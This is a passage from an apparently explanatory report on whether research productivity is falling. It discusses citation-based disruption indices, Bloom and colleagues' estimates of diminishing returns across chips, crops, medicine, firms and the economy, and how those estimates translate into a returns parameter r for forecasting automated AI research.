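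The measured trend in disruption depends on how papers are weighted. *Is disruption decreasing, or is it accelerating?* (Bentley, Borycz and colleagues, 2023) recalculates disruption with an index that allows for the growth in publishing and weights papers by their impact. The index stayed close to its neutral value for fifty years and has risen modestly since 2000. According to *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?*, the same study found a steep decline between 1930 and 1950, so it does not contradict every report of a fall. But someone who inferred r from disruption would reach different conclusions from the weighted trend than from the unweighted one.

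The example left out refinements, which also contribute to progress. A paper can be very useful without being disruptive, as with Kohn and Sham's method for calculating the behaviour of electrons. Narayanan and Kapoor mention AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which the index does not classify as disruptive.

Some improvements in AI software bear directly on r. Tadepalli mentions two from 2022: removing duplicated text from the web pages used for training, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of training data for a given computing budget. Both refined an existing way of training models, and both raised software efficiency, whatever their disruption scores.

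Tadepalli uses these improvements to illustrate diminishing returns, because developers can make each one only once. A field can therefore run out of easy refinements without its disruption score changing, or become less disruptive while its refinements keep delivering large gains.

### Disruption and productivity growth

A direct link between disruption scores and productivity growth would partly solve the problem of size, but no study appears to estimate how productivity growth depends on the CD index. The closest studies use patent text.

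Kalyani (2024), in *The Creativity Decline*, measures the share of a patent's technical two-word phrases that did not appear in any patent during the previous five years, and classes patents in the top tenth as creative. Among listed American manufacturing firms between 1951 and 2015, each additional creative patent a firm filed was associated with 0.151 percentage points more productivity growth, and the figure was similar in three separate periods. Derivative patents, which contain little new terminology, had no such association.

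The national figures fit this pattern. Between 1981 and 2015, patents per person doubled while the average creativity of a patent fell by 47%. Over the long run, creative patents per person have a correlation of 0.76 with productivity growth, compared with −0.23 for all patents. This is the best evidence that less original inventions could accompany slower growth, but it is only a correlation. Kalyani calculates productivity from firms' revenue, which can also rise when a new product lets a firm charge higher prices.

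Creativity in this sense differs from disruption, because a patent can introduce new terms while building on older technology that later inventors go on citing. Kelly and colleagues use a different text measure, comparing the wording of patents to find those with the most influence on later ones. Kellogg Insight's *How Much Does Innovation Drive Economic Growth?* reports that productivity grew quickly after periods with many influential patents. But Kalyani notes that the average influence of patents has been rising, while their creativity has fallen. Both measures seem related to productivity, but whether the average patent has become better or worse depends on which one is used.

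The size of the effect also varies by period, industry and country, which a single conversion rate from breakthroughs to growth would not capture. Kuusi and Nevavuo found that breakthrough patents raised productivity on a large scale until the early 2010s, especially in information and communications technology. In other industries, productivity grew mainly where firms invested heavily in R&D after the breakthroughs appeared. There were also large differences between countries.

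*The Aggregate Effects of the Decline of Disruptive Innovation* (Bräuer, 2023) connects disruption to growth through a model. Bräuer calls a patent disruptive if the patents citing it otherwise cite mostly recent work. In his model, established firms protect their technology by hiring inventors who might have made it obsolete. As a field ages without disruption, fewer such inventors remain outside these firms. Bräuer sets the model's main parameters with data from 1980 to 1995 and projects the trend forward. In the projection, this ageing accounts for 75% of the observed decline in disruption, even though inventions do not become more difficult.

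The result shows that disruption can fall for reasons other than invention becoming harder. It does not show that defensive hiring caused the decline, because Bräuer built that mechanism into the model. If defensive hiring were the cause, the decline would be a poor guide to what happens when a developer's own AI systems do the research.

### Disruption within AI research

For models of automated AI research, the relevant trend would be disruption within AI, where the evidence conflicts. Tang and colleagues used citations to AI papers and found that disruption rose after 2014, but two other studies in the inventory found declines. A second 2024 article under the name of Tang and colleagues, in the *Journal of Informetrics*, measured disruption from the content of 665,000 papers instead of their citations and found a decline between 1961 and 2023. Van Zutphen's (2023) thesis, which used data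 up to 2020, found that AI papers had become less disruptive in the most recent years.

*Using the Disruptive Index to Benchmark Innovation in AI Research*, a student project by Lau and Lau at the University of Hong Kong, has newer data, covering four leading AI conferences from 2020 to 2024. The average disruption score fell in 2021 and then rose in 2023 and 2024, while the yearly number of papers roughly doubled. But the final sample of 16,202 papers is smaller than the conferences' combined output in 2020 and 2024 alone, and well over half of it comes from a single computer vision conference. Papers from 2024 had also had little time to collect citations.

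We can't infer r from either the fall in disruption across science as a whole or the rise in AI after 2014, because the AI studies leave out the same quantities as the general ones. If the general fall were evidence of a low r, the rise in AI would be evidence of a high one, and AI is the field that matters here. A sceptic who relies on Park and colleagues would therefore have to explain why the rise in AI doesn't count.

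AI papers are also an incomplete record of AI progress. Jurowetzki and colleagues (2025) found that AI researchers who moved from universities to companies later published less disruptive work. This may be because their research changed, or because companies keep some of their best ideas secret. An unpublished improvement in training can raise software efficiency without being cited.

### What a conversion would need

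To estimate r from disruption, a researcher would also need a measure of research effort for the same field and years as the citation data, and a measure of technology on a scale where a doubling means the same thing at every date. For AI, the technology measure could be the amount of computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance.

The researcher would then have to estimate the percentage gain from a disruptive work, how long the gain takes to appear and whether it has changed over time. Kalyani's estimates for creative patents show what this step might look like. Consolidating works need a separate estimate, since they may account for most of the progress. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* similarly separates two estimates for American firms, one of how research spending leads to patents and one of how patents lead to productivity growth, so that a change in one link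 does not look like a change in the other.

Most of this work would be unnecessary for estimating r, because a researcher can calculate the ratio from the growth rates of effort and technology without citation data. Disruption scores might still help to explain why r differs between fields or changes over time, but only after someone has measured r another way.

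## How economists measure whether ideas are getting harder to find

Economists measure research effort and technological progress directly. In almost every case in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), research effort rose steeply while the rate of improvement stayed level or fell. The detailed figures below come from the 2017 working paper, which differs slightly from the published article.

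### From spending to research productivity

Bloom and colleagues begin by choosing a measure of output, such as the number of transistors on a chip, and working out its percentage growth rate. They then estimate research effort, R, by dividing R&D spending by a researcher's wage. Research productivity is the ratio of the two:

research productivity = g_A / R

Suppose a company spends $10 million on R&D in a year when a researcher costs $50,000, so its research effort is 200 researchers. Twenty years later it spends $60 million and a researcher costs $100,000, so its effort is 600. If its product improved by 6% in both years, research productivity fell by two thirds, from 0.03% per researcher to 0.01%.

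R&D spending also pays for equipment and materials, so R is the number of researchers the money could have hired, not a headcount. Less able researchers count for less because they earn less. Adjusting the spending for general inflation instead would be misleading, because wages rise faster than prices in a growing economy. The same 200 people would cost more in real terms each year, so their progress per inflation-adjusted dollar would fall even if they kept improving the product at the same rate.

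Bloom and colleagues use the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree as the wage. The average graduate may have become less able as more people went to college. If so, this measure understates wage growth for workers of the same ability and overstates the growth of research effort. But the results were similar when they divided research spending by GDP per person instead.

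The study tests the common assumption in growth models that research productivity is constant. It counts ideas as percentage improvements, and Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

### Chips, crops, medicine, firms and the economy

The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, a continuously compounded rate of 35% a year. Bloom and colleagues treat this rate as constant. They add up the R&D of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers from around the world and find that research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or 6.8% a year.

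The size of the increase depends on which research is counted. It is eightfold if each company's R&D is weighted by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors, and 26-fold on a broader measure. For Intel alone it is 347-fold, but Intel did 0.4% of the industry's R&D in 1971, so that figure mostly reflects the company's growth.

The blog Nintil reworked the data using only the chip manufacturer TSMC and the companies that supply chip-making equipment. Their research effort rose about eightfold between 1995 and 2015, or more than 10% a year, which is faster than the main estimate of 6.8%. Nintil treats this rise as a match for the lowest industry-wide estimate, which is also eightfold, but that estimate covers 43 years rather than 20.

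American yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat have grown by around 1.5% a year since 1960. Between 1969 and 2009, research effort on better corn seed rose 23-fold, and research productivity fell even more, 52-fold, because yield growth also slowed. If research on protecting the crop from pests and weeds is included, effort rose only about fivefold and productivity fell 12-fold. Among the study's main estimates, research productivity rose only for cotton, by 1.3% a year with crop protection included.

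One measure of research output in medicine is the number of new drugs approved in the United States each year, which has shown little trend since 1970. Drug companies' research effort rose ninefold between 1970 and 2014. The number of new drugs per unit of effort fell to an eleventh of its 1970 level by 2007 and then recovered to a fifth.

A count of drugs ignores how useful each one is, so Bloom and colleagues also estimated the years of life saved by falling death rates from cancer and heart disease. They could not find data on R&D spending for each disease, so they used the number of scientific publications or clinical trials as the input. In the mid-1980s, more than eight years of life were saved per 100,000 people for each published cancer trial. By 2006 the figure was just over one. But cancer research had become more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s, so the decline over the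 whole period from 1975 to 2006 was smaller, a factor of 4.8 per trial and only 1.2 per publication.

These cases are not a random sample. In a passage quoted by Erdil and colleagues, Bloom and colleagues explain that they considered many others but could not match the research to the output. For example, the fall in the price of light depended on electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they did not know how to add up all the relevant R&D.

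To get a more representative picture, Bloom and colleagues studied publicly traded American companies. Among 469 companies with data for three decades, sales growth per unit of research effort fell about ninefold. These data are weaker because a company's sales can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to research. The main sample also leaves out any decade in which a company's sales shrank. When they included those companies and set very low or negative growth rates to 1%, the fall was still six- to eightfold.

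Even if research on each technology becomes less productive, the economy as a whole could avoid the problem by inventing new technologies. Economists test this with economy-wide data, measuring output as total factor productivity (TFP) and input as investment in intellectual property, which is mostly R&D but also includes software, books and films. Research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, and research productivity has fallen 41-fold. Economy-wide data can mislead, however, because a growing economy may spread its researchers over more products without assigning more to each. Case studies of single technologies help to rule that out.

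Most of the fall in research productivity in these figures comes from growth in research effort. For chips, it accounts for the entire fall, because the study assumes a constant rate of improvement and divides it by a number of researchers that rose 18-fold. For the economy, research productivity fell 41-fold because research effort rose 23-fold and TFP growth slowed by a factor of less than two.

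### From research productivity to r

The next step is to estimate β, the difficulty parameter. Bloom and colleagues assume no duplication, so λ is 1. Dividing the growth-rate form of Jones's equation by R then gives

g_A / R = δ · A^(−β)

Each 1% rise in A therefore lowers research productivity by about β%, so β is the rate at which research productivity falls divided by the rate at which the technology grows. For chips, β is 6.8/35, or about 0.2. When λ is 1, r is 1/β, so r for chips is about 5. For the whole economy, research productivity fell by 5.3% a year while TFP grew by roughly 1.5%. The estimate of β is 3.4 in the working paper and 3.1 in the published article, and the published value makes r about 0.32.

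The table converts a selection of the working paper's estimates.

| Output measure | Yearly fall in research productivity | β | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip, 1971–2014 | 6.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
| TFP, United States, 1930–2015 | 5.3% | 3.4 | 0.29 |
| Corn yields, seed research only, 1969–2009 | 9.9% | 7.2 | 0.14 |
| Corn yields, with crop protection, 1969–2009 | 6.2% | 4.5 | 0.22 |
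| Wheat yields, with crop protection, 1969–2009 | 3.3% | 3.7 | 0.27 |
| Companies' sales, three decades | 11.1% | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Companies' market value, three decades | 9.2% | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Companies' employment, three decades | 14.5% | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Companies' sales per worker, three decades | 4.5% | 1.1 | 0.9 |

Research productivity fell in every row of the table, but how fast it fell is a very poor guide to r. It fell faster for chips than for the whole economy, yet r is far above 1 for chips and far below 1 for the economy. Wheat has the slowest fall and one of the lowest values of r.

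This is because the technologies advanced by different amounts. A β of 0.2 means that each doubling of chip density lowers research productivity by only 13%, but density doubled more than 21 times between 1971 and 2014. TFP has only about tripled since the 1930s, but that was enough to lower research productivity 41-fold. Bloom and colleagues conclude that chips have the mildest diminishing returns of all their cases. Research productivity in chips fell quickly because demand for better chips kept drawing in more researchers, who advanced the technology faster.

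The well-known figures "eighteen times as many researchers" and "research productivity halves every 13 years" therefore can't be used as values of r. They measure how much research effort grew and how much productivity fell, but not how much the technology improved over the same period.

The two main results hold up reasonably well under other choices of data and method. For chips, r is between about 4.6 and 7.3 with the study's alternative measures of R&D, and 2.6 even with the Intel-only measure. For the economy, Erdil and colleagues get 0.27 by dividing the growth rate of TFP between 1948 and 2014 by that of research effort, and about 0.25 from a statistical model that allows for random fluctuations. They advise against the method Bloom and colleagues use to calculate β, because it can give wrong results when growth rates change, but find it works well on these data.

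### Why the data give only a ratio

Assuming that λ is 1 has a large effect on β but almost none on r. If effort and technology both grow steadily, a λ of 1 with a β of 0.2 fits the chip data exactly as well as a λ of 0.5 with a β of 0.1. In an appendix, Bloom and colleagues tried a λ of 0.75. The productivity of chip research then falls by 5.1% a year instead of 6.8%, which makes β about 0.15. Dividing 0.75 by 0.15 gives an r of 5, the same as when λ is 1.

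Estimating λ and β separately requires periods in which research effort sped up or slowed down, and the American data contain hardly any. Erdil and colleagues find that research effort and TFP rose together so steadily that their correlation is 0.974. The 67 years of data are equivalent to only about three independent observations for this purpose. They estimate λ at 1.3 (standard error 0.8) and β at 5.4 (standard error 2.5). Their estimate of the ratio λ/β is much more precise, at 0.25 (standard error 0.06), provided that λ is positive.

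So the data give a usable estimate of r but barely constrain λ − β, which determines how abruptly progress would speed up or slow down.

Erdil and colleagues also could not statistically reject the possibility that λ is 0, which would mean that research effort, as Bloom and colleagues measure it, has no influence on TFP. Two series that both rise steadily will look related whether or not one causes the other. This doesn't show that research is useless, and there are good independent reasons to think it matters. But anyone who calculates r from these growth rates is assuming that the measured effort caused the measured progress. Erdil and colleagues write that the estimate of 0.32 is reliable if one accepts that assumption, and that there is little reason to trust it otherwise.

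Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, object that the method divides each year's growth by the same year's researchers, but research adds to a stock of knowledge that raises productivity over many later years and gradually loses its value. For estimates of r, a fixed delay between research and its effect on productivity matters mainly when the growth rate of research effort changes.

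### How the unit of output changes r

The value of r also depends on what the researcher counts as a doubling of the technology. Let B = A^k be another measure of the same technology. For the same research effort, B's growth rate is k times that of A, so r is multiplied by k and β is divided by k.

The table applies this to chips, rounding the growth of effort to 7% a year. Only the first row uses a real measure of output.

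| Measure of progress in chips | Yearly growth | r |
|---|---|---|
| Number of transistors | 35% | 5 |
| A measure that doubles when the number of transistors quadruples | 17.5% | 2.5 |
| A measure that rises by 15% when the number of transistors doubles | 7% | 1 |
| A measure that rises by 7% when the number of transistors doubles | 3.5% | 0.5 |

All four rows describe the same chips and researchers. If doubling the number of transistors makes a chip 15% more valuable to its users, the r of 5 measured in transistors becomes 1 when measured in economic value.

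This is a practical problem because, as Nintil points out, the number of transistors is the most favourable measure of chip progress, and nearly everything else about chips has slowed down. On one benchmark of single-task processor speed, Intel's chips improved by a factor of 1.5 between 2016 and about 2020, or roughly 10% a year. If effort grew by 7% a year, that rate would imply an r of about 1.5. This is only a rough illustration, because the years differ from those in the main study and AMD's processors improved sixfold in the same period, partly by catching up.

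For companies, whether r is above the threshold depends on the measure of output. The estimate of r is 1.1 using market value, 0.9 using sales and 0.6 using employment, although each estimate uses a slightly different set of companies.

TFP is also sensitive to measurement, because economists can only calculate it as the part of output that measured inputs don't explain. Erdil and colleagues compare two sources on China since 1978. TFP grows by 3.6% a year in one and hardly at all in the other, mainly because they use different estimates of the size of the Chinese economy in 1978. With the same research effort, the second source would imply an r close to zero. The American figures are less controversial, but they still depend on choices such as how much growth to attribute to better education.

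The percentage scale is questionable for some outputs. Life expectancy in the United States has risen linearly rather than exponentially since 1950, by about 1.8 years per decade. Bloom and colleagues therefore count years of life saved instead of percentage gains, and give no value of β for medicine. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the working paper, questions more generally the use of percentage growth as the benchmark for whether ideas have become harder to find.

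No single unit is correct, but to compare r with the threshold of 1, a forecaster needs a unit in which doubling the technology doubles the amount of research it can do. Bloom and colleagues did not choose transistors or TFP to meet that requirement.

### Results from Germany and China

Boeing and Hünermund (2020), in *A Global Decline in Research Productivity?*, applied the method to companies in Germany and China. They wanted to check whether the decline was limited to the United States, where growth may simply have returned to normal after being unusually fast following the Second World War.

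The German data come from a survey that includes many small and medium-sized businesses, with up to 1,317 companies in each calculation. Depending on the measure of output, research productivity fell by between 2.4% and 7.8% a year from the 1990s onwards. At the average rate of 5.2%, research productivity halves about every 13 years, as in the American economy. Larger companies with big research budgets seem to account for most of the fall.

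Among companies listed on the Chinese stock market, research productivity fell by an average of 23.8% a year between the 2000s and the 2010s, which would halve it every three years. Research effort in these companies grew by about 22% a year, and this growth again accounts for most of the fall, so the fall does not necessarily mean that ideas became harder to find at that rate. When Boeing and Hünermund compared 2010–2014 with 2015–2019, the fall was only 7.3% a year. In a later essay for the OECD, they suggest that China was moving from imitating foreign technology to inventing its own.

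The results table reports how fast effort and research productivity changed, but not how fast output grew. These studies therefore support a positive β but don't provide a value of r for either country.

FORRT's *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this as the only replication of the American study and counts it as successful. It is successful in the sense that the same method gives a similar result on new data, but it cannot reveal errors in the method because it shares them. Boeing and Hünermund mention two such errors. A company may grow by taking customers from its competitors, so its sales overstate what its research achieved. Companies also benefit from research done elsewhere, so if these benefits shrank over time, each company's own research would appear to have become less productive.

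### How this evidence differs from the disruption index

Unlike the citation method, the economic method measures both research effort and technology, so it can produce an estimate of r. People still often cite the two kinds of evidence together. Macher and colleagues, for example, quote both studies in the same footnote as signs of a slowdown.

The two approaches can use the same data in opposite ways. Disruption studies treat the growing number of papers as the output of science, and use the average score to describe what kind of output it is. In their medical cases, Bloom and colleagues treat the number of papers as an input and measure output in years of life saved. If a field published ten times as many papers but saved the same number of years of life each year, its research productivity would fall to a tenth of its former level, whatever the papers' disruption scores.

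Incomplete early records can bias both approaches. Missing references made old papers and patents look too disruptive, and missing R&D spending would make old research look too productive. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge this risk and included companies that few people now remember, such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor, to avoid undercounting the R&D of the 1970s.

The likely effect on the estimate is much smaller, however. If the chip industry's research effort in 1971 was twice as large as the records show, it then rose ninefold (5.1% a year) instead of 18-fold, and r is about 7 instead of 5. If the American economy's research effort in the 1930s was twice as large as recorded, r rises from about 0.29 to 0.36. Both estimates stay well on the same side of 1, because spreading a factor of two over several decades changes the yearly growth rate only slightly. A wrong unit of output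 is a more serious error, since it changes the growth rate in every year.

The method also measures how much research productivity fell but doesn't identify the cause. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, for example, suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell rather than harder to find.

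## Whether falling research productivity means that ideas are harder to find

Bloom and colleagues attribute the whole fall in research productivity to β. *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas*, an online essay, objects that infinitely many parameter combinations fit the same data. It compares research to a car that burns more fuel every year without accelerating any faster, which could be because the engine is faulty or because the car is going uphill.

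Besides λ and β, the essay uses a third parameter, σ, which measures how strongly new ideas raise output. Under steady growth, the growth rate of output divided by that of research effort equals σλ/β. The table shows three ways to get a ratio of 0.32, the estimate for the American economy.

| Explanation | σ | λ | β | Output growth divided by effort growth | r for the ideas themselves (λ/β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
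| Ideas get harder to find | 1 | 1 | 3.1 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Researchers duplicate each other's work | 1 | 0.32 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Ideas raise output less than proportionally | 0.32 | 1 | 1 | 0.32 | 1 |

Attributing the fall in research productivity to λ instead of β leaves r unchanged but makes the slowdown in a fizzle more gradual. If AI systems did all the research, each doubling would take 4.3 times as long as the last in the first row and 1.6 times as long in the second. Attributing the fall to σ raises r for the ideas themselves to the threshold of 1.

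TFP has roughly tripled since the 1930s, so a β of 1 would have lowered research productivity by a factor of 3. It actually fell by a factor of 41. If r for the whole economy is really 1, something other than ideas getting harder to find must explain the remaining factor of 14.

### Rising returns for the companies that do research

In *The Rising Returns to R&D*, Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) doubt that research productivity has fallen, partly because companies have increased their research budgets. They argue that if each company's research were becoming 8% to 10% less productive every year, managers should have noticed and cut spending. This argument is suggestive at best, because a growing market can make research worth paying for even as ideas get harder to find, as in the chip industry.

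Their main evidence comes from confidential Census Bureau records of American manufacturers from 1976 to 2018, with about 670,000 yearly observations of individual factories. They estimate how much more productive a factory is when its owner spent more on R&D the year before, compared with other factories in the same narrow industry.

| | 1976–1991 | 1992–1999 | 2000–2007 | 2008–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
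| Gain in factory productivity associated with doubling R&D | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Yearly return on R&D, assuming 15% obsolescence | 8.8% | 5.8% | 21.6% | 23.5% |
| Estimated obsolescence rate | 12% | 8% | 24% | 32% |

The return is the extra yearly revenue from one more dollar of accumulated R&D. The obsolescence rate is the share of accumulated R&D that loses its commercial value each year. The productivity gain rises in much the same way when the researchers use only the R&D spending predicted by tax credits and each company's fixed characteristics. This makes it less likely that the result arises just because successful companies spend more on R&D.

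A company should keep investing in R&D until the return on the last dollar covers its cost, mainly interest and obsolescence. Real interest rates fell over the period and tax treatment became more generous, which should have lowered returns. Ando and colleagues conclude that obsolescence must have risen. They support this with a separate estimate, in the last row of the table, based on how much companies cut their own R&D when rivals spend more.

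Faster obsolescence could explain why returns to research are high while growth is flat. Suppose a company makes a product 5% better than its rival's and takes over a market worth $100 million a year. The company earns a large return, but customers only get a product 5% better. If another company is likely to do the same soon, the first has to earn its money back quickly, so it invests only when the yearly return is high. More research then goes into replacing existing products and less into creating new ones. Ando and Bessen use a related growth model to argue that this can slow economic growth for a time even if research productivity has not declined.

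The estimates imply that a company now needs about 2.6 times as much R&D as in the first period to keep its stock of commercially valuable knowledge constant. But society does not lose knowledge as fast as companies' knowledge loses its commercial value. When Lotus 1-2-3 replaced VisiCalc as the leading spreadsheet program in the 1980s, the research behind VisiCalc lost its commercial value, but spreadsheets got better.

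Ando and colleagues also suggest that returns net of obsolescence may have been stable, but this depends on assuming the same obsolescence rate in every period. With each period's own estimated rate, the gross return rises from about 8% to about 50%, and the net return rises from slightly negative to nearly 20%. Neither net figure is very plausible, so the upward trend is better established than the levels.

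The larger problem for estimating β is that the regressions compare factories within the same year, so they would not detect ideas becoming harder to find for every company at once. The study is therefore good evidence that R&D has become more valuable to the companies that do it, but it does not provide an estimate of β. If rising obsolescence did depress growth, Bloom and colleagues' β is too high by an unknown amount.

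### Private and technological returns

A private return is what a company gains from its own research. Models of automated AI research use a technological return, which is how much the technology improves when total research effort increases. The private return can be higher or lower than the technological one.

Suppose ten equal companies share a market. One of them doubles its R&D, makes its product 3% better than the others and doubles its sales. If all ten double their R&D, every product gets 3% better, but no company gains market share. Jones's equation should include only the 3% improvement in technology, not the larger private return that the first company earned by taking sales from the others.

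Private returns can also be too low. If competitors copy an invention, the inventor earns only part of its value, even though the technology improves everywhere. Nils Lehr, who studies how R&D is allocated among listed American companies, treats such spillovers as one reason companies' incentives differ from what would be best for growth.

The 1.3% gain from doubling R&D likewise measures only what a company's R&D adds to its own factories. It excludes what those factories gain from everyone else's research, so it should not be read as an r of about 0.02. Private returns still matter for forecasts in which revenue pays for research, because they affect how fast research effort grows, but they do not determine how much progress that effort produces.

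### From research to patents and from patents to growth

In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, the economist Teresa Fort and four co-authors try to find out which step between research and growth weakened. They match patents to nearly all private American employers from 1977 to 2021. Their data show the familiar puzzle that R&D roughly tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed fairly flat.

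The first link, from research to patents, seems to have held up. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of R&D rose for companies as a whole, but fell for those listed on the stock market. Within a company, doubling R&D was associated with about 20% more patents at the start of the period and 39% more by 2016. After accounting for companies' research, Fort and colleagues found a statistically significant decline in patenting common to all companies in only two of 18 tests. According to Asterisk, breakthrough patents per dollar, identified from their wording, tripled.

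The second link, from patents to growth, also held. Companies whose stock of patents grew faster had faster growth in sales per worker, and this relationship was strongest in the later years. The decline was in the growth that patents do not predict, especially after 2002. The study does not identify the cause. One possibility Fort and colleagues raise is that companies now benefit less from each other's ideas. If so, part of the technological return to research has fallen, even though each company's own patents are as useful to it as before.

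More patents per dollar would not by itself show that β is zero. Patents per researcher measure the absolute number of new ideas, whereas Bloom and colleagues measure percentage growth. If β is 0.5, λ is 1 and the stock of ideas quadruples, each researcher produces twice as many new ideas a year, but the percentage growth per researcher halves, so both studies could be right. If a patent always represented the same amount of progress, the patent data would point to a β below 1 and, if there is no duplication, an r above 1.

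That is a big assumption, because companies file some patents mainly to block competitors. Argente, Baslandze and colleagues (2025), in *Patents to Products*, find that patents are less closely tied to new products at larger companies. They also find that market leaders' patents bring in more revenue than the leaders' own new products explain, and are associated with less innovation by competitors. The second link is therefore less reassuring, since a patent that keeps a rival out can raise sales per worker without improving any technology. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that companies may never patent the ideas that matter most for growth.

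If their interpretation is correct, much of the fall in research productivity is due to σ rather than β, as in the third row of the first table. An r calculated from TFP would still describe how output responded to research in the past, but it would understate how fast research improves the technology itself.

### Markets and institutions

An article in Asterisk argues that markets have become worse at rewarding good ideas. It cites work by Decker and colleagues, who found that the average company's productivity grew as fast as before, but that less productive companies gained market share. Suppose two companies have productivity of 100 and 150 and equal market shares, so the average is 125. Both improve by 10%, to 110 and 165. If their shares stay equal, the average also rises by 10%. If the weaker company's share grows to 60%, the average rises by only 5.6%, to 132, even though both companies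 innovated just as successfully.

The reason for this shift is unclear. Akcigit and Ates, whom Asterisk also cites, attribute most of the decline in business dynamism to lagging companies failing to catch up with leaders, but they do not establish why catching up became harder.

Market failures cannot explain the 18-fold fall in research productivity for chips, however. The number of transistors on a chip does not depend on which company sells the most, and the extra research effort went into the technology itself. Market failures are a more plausible explanation for the declines measured using total factor productivity and company sales.

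Another institutional explanation is that research may have become less productive because inventors moved to large, established companies. Akcigit and Goldschlag found that inventors who make this move become 6% less innovative. *Innovative Resources Moving to Large Firms Isn't Reason for Slowed Productivity Growth* (2025), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, objects that their study starts in 2000, at the peak of the dot-com bubble, when start-ups employed unusually many inventors. It also objects that patents mostly capture new products and miss improvements to production processes, which large companies are good at. Even without these objections, a 6% loss among inventors who move is tiny compared with a 41-fold decline in research productivity.

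*Academic Bubbles* (Lowery, Sockin and Tranchero, 2026) suggests that academic researchers may crowd into established fields because they earn credit mainly through citations. If crowding gets worse as more people do research, λ is lower. That would not change r as a summary of the past, but allocating researchers better could raise it.

If institutions got worse over time, that would lower δ, the overall pace of progress in Jones's equation. Bloom and colleagues hold δ constant, so the decay would show up in their estimates as a high β. But to bring r for the economy up to 1, institutions would have had to become about 14 times less effective since the 1930s. Research productivity also declined fairly steadily over the whole period, which Nintil cites against explanations that rely on science having changed around 1970.

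Chipmakers offer a small example of how much organisation can matter to research productivity. Between 1996 and 2015, Intel increased its R&D spending 6.7-fold and its competitor AMD 2.4-fold, according to Nintil, yet AMD's processors improved more in the following years. The comparison is not entirely fair, because AMD was catching up and had outsourced its manufacturing. But it shows that a company can become less productive at research without its field running out of ideas.

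### Less able researchers

The average researcher may also have become less able. *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) estimates that researchers' share of the American labour force grew from 0.6% in 1960 to 1.4% in 2017. If the most able people were already doing research in 1960, the newcomers lowered the average ability of researchers.

Bloom and colleagues divide R&D spending by wages, but this does not correct for a decline in researchers' ability if graduates in general have become less able, because the average wage then falls along with researchers' pay.

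Ekerdt and Wu estimate that researchers' average ability fell by 49%, using earnings to infer ability. People who left research had earned about 8% less than those who stayed, which suggests that researchers on the margin are less able than average. But most of the estimated fall comes from the expansion of higher education. The share of workers with a degree rose from about 10% to 37%, and graduates' earnings became more unequal, as one would expect if universities were admitting people with a wider range of ability. In an appendix from July 2026, Ekerdt and Wu (2026) put the fall in researchers' average ability at 52.6% between 1960 and 2021.

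Accounting for the fall in researchers' ability lowers β substantially. Ekerdt and Wu take the number of researchers to have grown by 2.6% a year and TFP by 1.5%, so with λ at 1, β is 2.6/1.5, or about 1.7. But a 49% fall in ability over 57 years is about 1.2% a year, so effective research effort grew by only 1.4% a year, and β is about 0.93. This raises r from 0.58 to 1.08, which takes it across the threshold.

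But whether the corrected r exceeds 1 depends on the figures used. The same paper reports that the number of researchers grew about sixfold between 1960 and 2017, or 3.1% a year, which would make the corrected r about 0.8. The correction changes Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the period since the 1930s even less. Halving researchers' ability accounts for a factor of two in the 41-fold fall in research productivity, which lowers β from 3.4 to about 2.7 and raises r from 0.29 to about 0.36.

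The estimate of ability also assumes that selection caused all of the increase in graduates' earnings inequality. If technology or changes in how companies set pay also contributed, ability fell by less than estimated. Some independent evidence supports a decline. When Denmark expanded its PhD programmes, the average IQ of new students dropped substantially, according to a study that Ekerdt and Wu cite. American scientists and engineers in a 1997 survey cohort also had lower test scores than those in a 1979 cohort, while other workers' scores did not show a similar decline.

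Patent records are more ambiguous. Inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s collected about 43% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after controlling for the year of the patent. Ekerdt and Wu point out that this could be because new inventors now have to learn more before they can contribute, which would be evidence that ideas are getting harder to find.

Selection, like duplication, makes additional researchers less productive, but it depends on the share of people who do research, not their number. It stops once that share stops rising, even if the population keeps growing. An r based on the number of researchers can therefore describe the past correctly and still be too low for a future in which the average ability of researchers is stable, as it would be if they were identical copies of an AI system.

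### Mismeasured research effort

Official statistics miss a lot of research. Ekerdt and Wu note that companies outside manufacturing report only 30% of American R&D and that Walmart, which grew rapidly for decades, reports none. This does not bias r if the missing share stays constant, because measured effort then grows at the same rate as true effort. If the missing share has grown, true effort rose faster than measured effort and r is even lower than estimated. If companies have started to label more of their ordinary work as R&D, perhaps to claim tax credits, true effort rose more slowly and r is higher.

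The choice of price index seems to matter less. Nintil recalculated the research effort of TSMC and its suppliers using consumer prices instead of wages, and the increase between 1995 and 2015 was still about eightfold. Neither this change nor a different selection of chip companies made research productivity constant. Measurement error may well have shifted the estimates of β, but it is unlikely to have caused the decline.

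### Growth by constant amounts

All the estimates of β so far start from the expectation that a constant number of researchers should produce constant percentage growth. The economist Thomas Philippon argued in 2022 that TFP instead grows by constant amounts, because new ideas add to the existing stock of knowledge rather than multiplying it. The table shows what happens if 1,000 researchers always add two units of TFP a year.

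| | Start | After 50 years | After 150 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFP | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| Yearly gain from 1,000 researchers | 2 units | 2 units | 2 units |
| Yearly growth rate | 2% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Researchers needed for 2% growth | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |

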